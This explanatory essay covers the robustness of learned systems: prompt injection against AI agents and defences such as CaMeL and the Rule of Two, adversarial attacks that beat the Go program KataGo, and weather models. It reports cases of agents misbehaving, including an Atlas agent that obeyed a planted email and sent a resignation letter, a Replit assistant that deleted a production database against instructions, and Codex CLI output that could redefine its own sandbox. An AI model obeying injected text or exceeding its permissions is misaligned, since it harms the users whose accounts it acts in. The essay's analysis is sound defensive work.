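Candidates could also cheat older screening programs, which counted keywords, by stuffing their CVs with the right words. But those programs could only count keywords, so no CV could make them send an email. Programmers get this worst-case guarantee without trying whenever they write a program with a short list of possible actions, and they lose it when they use an agent that chooses its own actions.

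### How databases keep instructions apart from data

Web developers had a similar problem with databases. Programs query most databases in a language called SQL, and many early websites built each query by pasting a visitor's words into a template. A staff directory might look up a phone number like this:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Lee'`

Now suppose that a visitor types `Lee' OR 'a' = 'a` into the search box instead of a name. The website pastes it in and sends the database this query:

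`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Lee' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The quotation mark after "Lee" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the visitor gets the whole staff list. This is SQL injection, and worse versions of it let an attacker change the database or run code on its server.

A parameterised query ends the problem. The developer writes the query with a gap in it:

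`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it handles the visitor's text. It then compares that text, whatever it contains, with the names in the table. The odd string above becomes the name of an employee who does not exist, and the search finds nothing. In symbols, with Q for the developer's query and v for the visitor's text,

result = run( parse(Q), v )

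Only Q goes through the parser, so no value of v can add a command. The developer does not need to predict what attackers will type, and the protection does not depend on how often they try.

SQL injection attacks continued even after the cure was known. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The default tools changed only after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

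### Why a language model has no such boundary

The screening system handles a CV in four steps:

1. Conventional code joins the developer's instructions and the CV into one text, usually with markers between the parts.
2. It converts the text into a single sequence of tokens.
3. The model generates its answer one token at a time, each based on the whole sequence so far.
4. If the answer contains a request to use a tool, such as an email program, conventional code carries out the request.

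With I for the instructions and d for the document, the third step is

next token = f( I followed by d )

No separate parser handles I alone. The same parameters process every token, and any token can affect what comes next. The markers do show the model which part is which, and developers train models to give priority to instructions outside the document. But the model learns this priority from examples, as it learns everything else, so it holds for most inputs and nobody can prove that it holds for all of them. David C writes that such methods overlay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that doesn't distinguish between them.

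Attaching an unforgeable label to every token from the document would not be enough. A database only has to store a name or compare it with other names, but a language model's output has to depend on what the document says, because a summary that did not would be worthless. The model therefore has to let the document influence its output in some ways and not in others, and nobody has an exact rule for telling them apart. Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, for example when they forward an email from their manager and write "please do this".

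### The confused deputy

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that somebody will find an equivalent of the parameterised query. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. In Norm Hardy's example from 1988, a compiler was allowed to write to a company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

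Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler, just by having it open the user's file with the user's permissions instead of its own. An agent is harder to fix because it cannot reliably identify the source of each request in its input. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that confusion will sometimes happen and to limit its consequences.

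If a model can use a tool, the developer should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to that tool. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have only the tools that the company would give to a stranger.

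Some systems cannot tolerate the risk that remains whatever the developer does. David C concludes that such a system may not be a good use for a language model.

### From a planted email to a resignation letter

ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent mode that can click and type in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an attack program put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

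OpenAI ran the attack itself, so nobody lost a job, and it then released a version of the agent trained to resist such attacks. Outsiders have found similar flaws. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after the launch, one user showed that buttons on a web page could secretly put text on the clipboard, which the agent might then paste. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, says that EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data without the victim doing anything.

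All of these show that attacks are possible in products that people use, but not that criminals carry them out. Incident records do not always distinguish possible attacks from actual ones. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes a flaw in Atlas as an incident rather than a hazard because somebody could exploit it.

### What attackers have put on the web

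In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on public web pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google searched automatically for well-known phrases from such attacks, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text seemed out of place on its page, and had people check the output. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

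The genuine attempts were mostly pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI agent to change its tone, or advertising, such as a business telling assistants to recommend it over its competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one directed them to a page that sends an endless stream of text. A few pages tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought these commands were unlikely to work and saw no sign that criminals were using the better methods researchers had published in 2025.

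Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents. That is a fair account of the trend, but it makes the threat sound more advanced than what Google found. However, searching for familiar phrases finds crude attacks more easily than careful ones, so the method may explain part of the low sophistication. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a scan of web pages cannot find attacks in private email.

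The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, reported on agents in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises the report. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. It lists actual flaws, vendors' warnings and breaches in nearly every category, whereas a year earlier it had listed plausible threats. Coding agents produce most of the new data on attacks.

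Some of the worst events in the report did not depend on prompt injection. In March 2026 an automated attacker stole a publishing credential and uploaded two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agents depend on. People downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, with no attacker involved.

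In the August 2026 update of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the top ten if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried. The count could change quickly as agents gain access to more money and data.

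### Training models and filtering what they read

Most defences against prompt injection try to make the model ignore injected instructions or to detect them before the model reads them. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). For most of the 12, the reported success rate of attacks had been near zero.

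Those rates usually came from fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attack adapt to each defence. A program proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one, and it repeated this many times. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break defences by hand. For most of the 12 defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences fell into four groups:

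- Some changed the wording around the document, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the document. On a standard set of attacks, as few as 1% succeeded. Against the adaptive attack, the figure was above 95% for both methods.
- Others trained the model on examples of attacks. One of these models had let through 2% of the standard attacks, and it let through 96% of the adaptive ones.
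- Filters used a separate model to detect attacks. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the best failed 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notices, so a stricter filter would also have blocked legitimate text.
- The last group relied on a hidden test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One such defence failed 76% of the time even when the attack program had no information about it, and 95% of the time when it did.

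On a selected set of problems, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively solved every one. In image recognition, by contrast, programs find adversarial inputs much better than people do. But the overall pattern resembles the long history of broken image defences, and Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers have tested language-model defences even less strictly than they tested image defences a decade ago.

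The attackers could use a great deal of computing power, and against the filters they saw a confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, rather than how much effort that would take. A criminal who sends one email to a company and never learns what happened to it is in a much weaker position, although he can often buy the same product and practise on it. Filters are cheap to run and stop crude attacks, so Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as one part of a defence. Most of the pages that Google found contain text that a filter should catch.

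Models have become much harder to attack since then. In a November 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Repeated attempts raised the figure to 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some of the model's defences evidently hold however often the attacker tries.

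The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that by July 2026, attackers given 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Cross describes OpenAI's report in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its order of priorities but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure matters more for agents, and means about one indirect attack in 35 worked.

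The largest improvement was in web browsing. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Anthropic's models, with and without the extra safeguards in its products. The first three rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (the documents that developers publish with new models). The last row comes from The Decoder's article on Opus 5.

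| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

*Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that the 0.68% for Mythos Preview was one success in 148. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with safeguards on 129 scenarios, so small differences between the last two rows mean little, but the drop from 80% to below 1% is far too large to be chance.

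A low attack success rate is more trustworthy when the testers tried harder. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the last figure only to 57.1%. The coding result alone would therefore give a badly misleading picture of the model's security. Fifteen attempts is also few compared with the thousands of emails a criminal can send.

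There is some reason to expect newer training methods to resist attacks better than the ones Nasr and colleagues broke. The researchers note that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only through adversarial training with freshly generated attacks. OpenAI now does something similar for Atlas, using a language model it trained to attack the agent. This attacker can try an injection in a simulator, study the agent's reasoning, and revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. The attacker found strategies that human testers had missed. But, as with images, the agent becomes robust mainly to attacks like those it trained on.

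### Limiting what an agent can combine

A different approach accepts that some injections will work and takes away what they need to do damage. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a list of three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

An injected instruction in the untrusted content tells the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. If any of the three properties is missing, this theft cannot happen. Meta turned the list into a "Rule of Two", which allows an agent to have at most two of the properties in a session unless a person approves its actions.

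A developer can easily apply the rule with ordinary access controls, without judging whether a text is malicious. An agent that researches a topic on the web and writes to strangers must not have access to the company's files. An agent that searches those files and sends reports may read only what employees wrote.

An email assistant already has two of the properties in the Rule of Two, because an inbox holds private data and anybody can send text to it. Under the rule, the assistant may not send anything without approval. This is a reasonable way to draft replies, but a user who approves forty messages a day will probably stop reading them closely.

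The rule also does not cover everything an attacker might want. The agent that resigned for its user only needed to read a stranger's email and send one of its own, without stealing any private data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, says both ideas help reduce damage, but that attacks have already worked with only two of the properties present. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files has no private data to leak, but a page could still contain instructions to delete them.

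### Exact code around the model

The most ambitious defence puts a boundary around the model instead of inside it, like the one a parameterised query puts between commands and data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich describe such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan without ever reading untrusted text and another read that text without being able to use tools.

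Suppose that a user types: "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and emails it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program one line at a time.
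3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the notes to the reading model. This model can only return a value of the requested type, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value that records where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

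Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. If he adds an instruction to delete the user's files, the program won't follow it, because the program was complete before either model saw the notes and contains no command to delete anything. If he instead replaces Bob's address with his own, the two-model design alone would not stop the attack, since the program still does what the planning model wrote. CaMeL stops it in the last step, because the label shows that the address came from the notes and the attacker is not on the list of people who may see the document.

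Even an attacker who completely controls the model that reads the untrusted text cannot cause an action that the policy forbids. This worst-case guarantee is possible in a system containing a language model because the policy governs who may receive which data, a rule people can specify, and leaves the interpretation of language to the models.

CaMeL's security guarantee makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also uses nearly three times as many tokens. Planning before reading is a handicap whenever the plan should depend on what the text contains. If a user writes "do whatever the email from my landlord asks", the planning model cannot write a program in advance, because the right actions depend on the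 untrusted email.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on how good its policies are, and somebody has to write one for every tool. A policy that is too strict constantly interrupts users, and one that is too loose lets attacks through. CaMeL also does not make the reading model's answers true. A planted sentence can still distort a summary, and the policy won't block the summary if it goes only to the user. The interpreter checks whether an action is permitted, but unlike a proof checker, it can't check whether an answer is correct.

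Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CaMeL, collected simpler designs later in 2025. In the most restrictive, the model picks one action from a fixed list and never sees the result. In another, which suits the CV example well, a separate copy of the model reads each CV and may return only a score, and conventional code sorts the scores. A candidate can still raise his own score with hidden text, but he cannot change anyone else's or make the system send an email.

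Commercial products in 2026 use looser versions of these ideas. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Auto Mode, which produced the 0% figure for Opus 5, scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attacker has to get past both. The evidence for Auto Mode is a success rate in tests, not a proof like CaMeL's. Atlas asks for confirmation before some actions, such as purchases, and offers a logged-out mode in which the agent cannot send mail from the user's account, even if text it reads tells it to.

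Conventional code gives this protection only if the attacker cannot change what it relies on. Two flaws in OWASP's June report illustrate this. The coding tool Cursor had a list of safe commands that its agent could run without asking. An attacker could alter the agent's environment so that a harmless command on the list ran the attacker's code, and the list made the attack easier because Cursor approved the command automatically. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could redefine the limits of the sandbox, the enclosed area meant to contain it. Both are ordinary programming errors that developers can fix with a patch.

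### A permanent flaw or a manageable risk

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, thinks the problem is fundamental to the technology. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he writes that no agentic AI system is secure against these attacks and that most developers are pretending the problem does not exist. Fogel similarly calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. On this view, better training makes attacks succeed less often but does not remove their cause, and each new tool an agent gains makes a successful attack more valuable to the attacker.

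OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams against people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expects to work on the problem for years. But banks and shops operate profitably despite fraud. They limit payment sizes, watch for odd behaviour and reverse some transactions. OpenAI hopes that people will eventually trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a capable, security-conscious colleague.

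The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. OpenAI concedes that firm guarantees are difficult, and the National Cyber Security Centre also recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. They differ over how much an agent should be allowed to do while the risk remains.

The comparison with fraud is weakest on scale. People differ, so a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but every copy of a model has the same parameters, so an injection that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others. If an attacker emails a million users of the same assistant and 0.1% of the attempts succeed, the attacker gets 1,000 victims with almost no effort. Identical copies also help the defender. Unlike a bank training its staff, OpenAI could retrain its agent against the resignation attack and give the new version to every Atlas user.

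The results from 2026 support OpenAI's view for tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse. An attack success rate of 2% after 15 attempts is tolerable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but much too high for one that can pay invoices from a company's account without approval, because a single successful attack may cost more than the assistant saves in a year. For that kind of task, the choice is between a design such as CaMeL, which completes fewer tasks and needs hand-written policies, and the Centre's advice not to use a language model at all.

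OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as asking it to go through their email and take whatever action is needed. A user who follows this advice has to plan and supervise more of the task, which is the work the agent was supposed to take over.

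## Playing Go: an exact method that is too slow to run

Go is a two-player board game whose rules fit on a page. Unlike a spam filter or a chatbot, a Go program has an exact specification. There is also a method that always meets this specification, but no computer could finish running it.

The players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) defines a chain as stones of one colour that connect along the lines, and its liberties as the empty points next to it. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and takes it off the board. Most rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. White usually gets a few extra points for moving second, including a half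 point that prevents draws.

### Searching every possible game

These rules determine the correct moves exactly. Let 1 stand for a win by Black and 0 for a win by White. Every position then has a value:

- If the game is over, the value is the result.
- If Black is to move, it is the largest value among the positions that Black can reach in one move.
- If White is to move, it is the smallest value among the positions that White can reach in one move.

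A move is correct if it leads to a position with the same value as the current one. Exhaustive game-tree search finds such a move by trying every move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. Positions cannot repeat, so the search would eventually finish.

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Looking only ten moves ahead means checking 250¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would take about 30 million years, and many games last more than 200 moves.

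A better exact method could skip many of these sequences, but the savings have limits. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* shows that a version of the problem, for boards of any size and with past positions given in compressed form, is complete for exponential space, so the memory needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. The result does not settle how hard the ordinary board is, but in practice exact play is feasible only on tiny boards. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues report that David Wu, who develops the Go program KataGo, considers even the 8-by-8 board only tentatively solved.

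### A short search with a learned estimate

A program can instead look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning. Chess programmers could write a useful estimate by hand, starting from the values of the pieces. In Go, all the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. Earlier Go programs estimated a position by playing it out many times with random moves and counting the wins. They reached amateur level, but progress stalled before they could match professionals.

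Google DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced most of this guesswork with neural networks. They learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts, and then from games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Its single network took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

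Both outputs guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. From each position already in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined so far after move c, and P(c) is the network's probability for that move. N(c) is the number of times the search has tried c, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and α is a constant.

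Suppose that α is 1 and N is 100. Move A has an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 80 tries, so its score is about 0.66. Move B has an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1, but it has only 4 tries, so its score is 0.7. The search therefore tries B next. After a set number of these steps, called visits, the program usually plays the move it has tried most.

The program then trains on its own games. Training shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves the search favored, and its estimates toward the actual results. The better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this self-play as a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. The same method also worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only their rules.

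KataGo, which Wu published in 2019 and anyone can download, works in much the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that it plays like a weak professional with no search at all and better than any human from about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is over 600 points above the best human's, enough to win about 97% of games. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the strongest human players, beat KataGo 2–1, but with a head start of two stones.

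### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from their losses, and it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the new program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random parameters and played weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

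The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Some people objected that human players would have considered KataGo ahead, although it lost under the scoring rules it had trained on. Wang and colleagues then added a few lines of conventional code that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost every game after that.

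They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which wins by actually capturing stones. This attacker used 14% of KataGo's training compute and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| Visits per move by KataGo | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
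| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A single rating cannot describe all three results, because under such a rating whoever beats a strong player is probably stronger still.

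People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, with no help from a computer. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

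### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

A surrounded group of stones is lost unless it can connect to friendly stones outside, capture some of the stones around it, or enclose two separate empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill. KataGo usually judges this well. It often fails when its stones form a closed ring, which researchers call a cyclic group. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
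2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the inner stones, which have few liberties and no way out. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker placed the inner stones on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

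The ring shape itself seems to cause the mistake. The researchers took positions containing a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones to break it. This barely affected the score and did not change which groups were safe or which move was best, but KataGo's estimate changed dramatically. Wu suggested that the network had learned to judge safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. Such rings are rare in normal games, so a network can misjudge them and still have a low average loss.

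### What more search can fix

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly, so giving it more time to search is an obvious defence, and it does help. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But a search that relies on a mistaken estimate may not reveal the danger until it reaches the capture, and the attacker learned to set traps further ahead. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an earlier version of the attacker captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. For the final version, playing against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. With 250 possible moves per turn, two extra moves multiply the number of possible sequences by 62,500. Monte Carlo tree search skips most of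 these sequences, and may skip those that reveal the trap.

With ten million visits per move, KataGo takes over an hour to choose each move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave it a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### Three attempted defences

Wu started training KataGo against the attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

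Tseng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, tested this defence again after more training. They also tested a longer form of adversarial training, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns improving for nine rounds. A third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

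| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
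| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the attackers in the table use some form of ring. The differences between the rings are subtle to a person and hardly affect how to defend against them, but a network that had learned to handle one kind often failed against another.

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from the attacker that beat the December version, and it reduced that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. But adapting an older attacker to the new version took the researchers only 293 days of computing on one graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo. As with images, training on known attacks works much better against those attacks than against new ones.

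Another attack beat the December version without using a ring. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then needed to recapture one, but the rule against repeating positions forbade it. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, even though KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Extra search largely stopped this attack and two more ring attacks on the program from the nine-round experiment, which won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The attackers in the table remained dangerous at search depths well beyond what KataGo needs to beat any human.

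The nine rounds made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, and the original version beat the retrained one in 66% of games. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so this defence was limited by how hard it was to produce enough varied attacks. It might work better if finding attacks took much less computing.

The transformer result is weaker evidence that attacks need little computing, because the attacker used more computing than the program it beat. It does show that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer networks and lowered a measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%, but they used 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026,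 mainly because they play better for the same amount of computing.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. In idealised versions of self-play, a program eventually learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program mostly plays opponents with the same weaknesses as its own. If neither copy of KataGo can attack a ring, neither is likely to learn to defend one. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, though the researchers did not test this. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, one reader suggested that the attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. That fits the longer traps but does not explain why breaking the ring changes KataGo's estimate so much.

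### Superhuman on average, unreliable at worst

A vague task, wrong labels or a lack of skill could explain a learned system's errors in the earlier cases, but not KataGo's. The rules of Go are exact, every training game ends with a definite result, and KataGo is far better than any human at ordinary play. Attackers can make only legal moves. Playing well also need not conflict with resisting attacks, because a perfect player would do both. Yet KataGo makes mistakes that an amateur would avoid, and attackers can reliably cause them.

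An exact specification is not enough to make a learned system secure. The rules of Go define the correct move in every position, but checking KataGo's moves against that definition would require a search too long to run. When the fault was a premature pass, a programmer could prevent it with a simple rule in code. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for rings that covers every variant and leaves KataGo's ordinary play intact.

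KataGo's excellent record did not reveal the problem either. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. A rating measures results against the opponents a program has met, and KataGo's opponents were trying to play good Go.

### Free access and a game without victims

The attacker had advantages that many real attackers would lack. It could run KataGo's network on any position and play a million games against an opponent that never changed. Training the attacker took about 2,200 days (six years) of computing on one graphics processor. A company that kept its model private, limited the number of games and updated the model during an attack would be much harder to beat in this way.

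This access is realistic for KataGo, though, because anyone can download the program. Secrecy gives only partial protection. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. Once people understood the strategy, they could use it without the network or the computing power. They have used it successfully against FineArt, whose owner, the Chinese company Tencent, does not publish its code.

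Nobody is harmed when KataGo loses a game. Gilmer and colleagues require a realistic attacker with something to gain, so by their standard this is not a security problem. The experiments are still useful because Go makes errors unusually easy to identify, and because the results show that skill alone will not remove such errors.

They are less useful for predicting how often other systems will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An opponent in Go has a hundred or more moves in which to steer the game towards a strange position, where a single mistake can lose it. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in messier settings, which is plausible for the learned model alone. But an engineer who puts a learned model into a product can often limit what outsiders control, check the output or let a person reverse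 a bad decision, none of which the rules of Go allow.

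## Weather forecasting: a learned model beside a physical one

No computer can search Go exhaustively, but weather forecasters had a working method long before anyone trained a model to do the job. Since the 1950s they have computed forecasts from the physical laws that govern how air moves, warms and carries moisture. Learned models now often outperform this method with a small fraction of the computation. However, small changes in their input can make their forecasts wrong, and nobody knows how much of this weakness physical models share.

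### How a physical forecast works

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each. Physical equations give the rate at which each value is changing, and the program uses these rates to move the whole atmosphere forward by a short step. In its simplest form,

new value = old value + rate of change × length of step

The program repeats this until it reaches the time of the forecast. ICON, a model developed by the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, takes steps of 36 seconds when its cells are 20 km wide, or 2,400 steps for each day of the forecast. Smaller cells give more detail but need shorter steps. With cells 2.5 km wide, ICON has 64 times as many cells and takes eight times as many steps, so it needs about 500 times as much computation.

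Many clouds are smaller than even these cells. Programmers approximate their effects with simplified formulas, which are a leading source of uncertainty in physical models.

The program also needs a starting point. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites supply observations, with satellites providing about 90% of the data. The observations contain errors and rarely fall exactly on the grid. A procedure called data assimilation combines them with a recent short forecast, known as the background. For a single temperature x, it chooses the value that makes this sum smallest:

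(x − background)² / σ_b² + (x − observation)² / σ_o²

Here σ_b and σ_o are the standard deviations of the errors in the background and the observation. Suppose the background is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a satellite reading is 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The estimate is 10.4 °C, closer to the background, which has the smaller typical error.

Forecasters usually run the model many times from slightly different starting points. The spread of this ensemble of forecasts indicates how uncertain the weather is.

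### Faster forecasts, and usually better ones

Most learned weather models train on about 40 years of past weather instead of using physical equations. The data usually come from ERA5, a record that combines old observations with a physical model. Given the current state of the atmosphere, a learned model predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for its next step.

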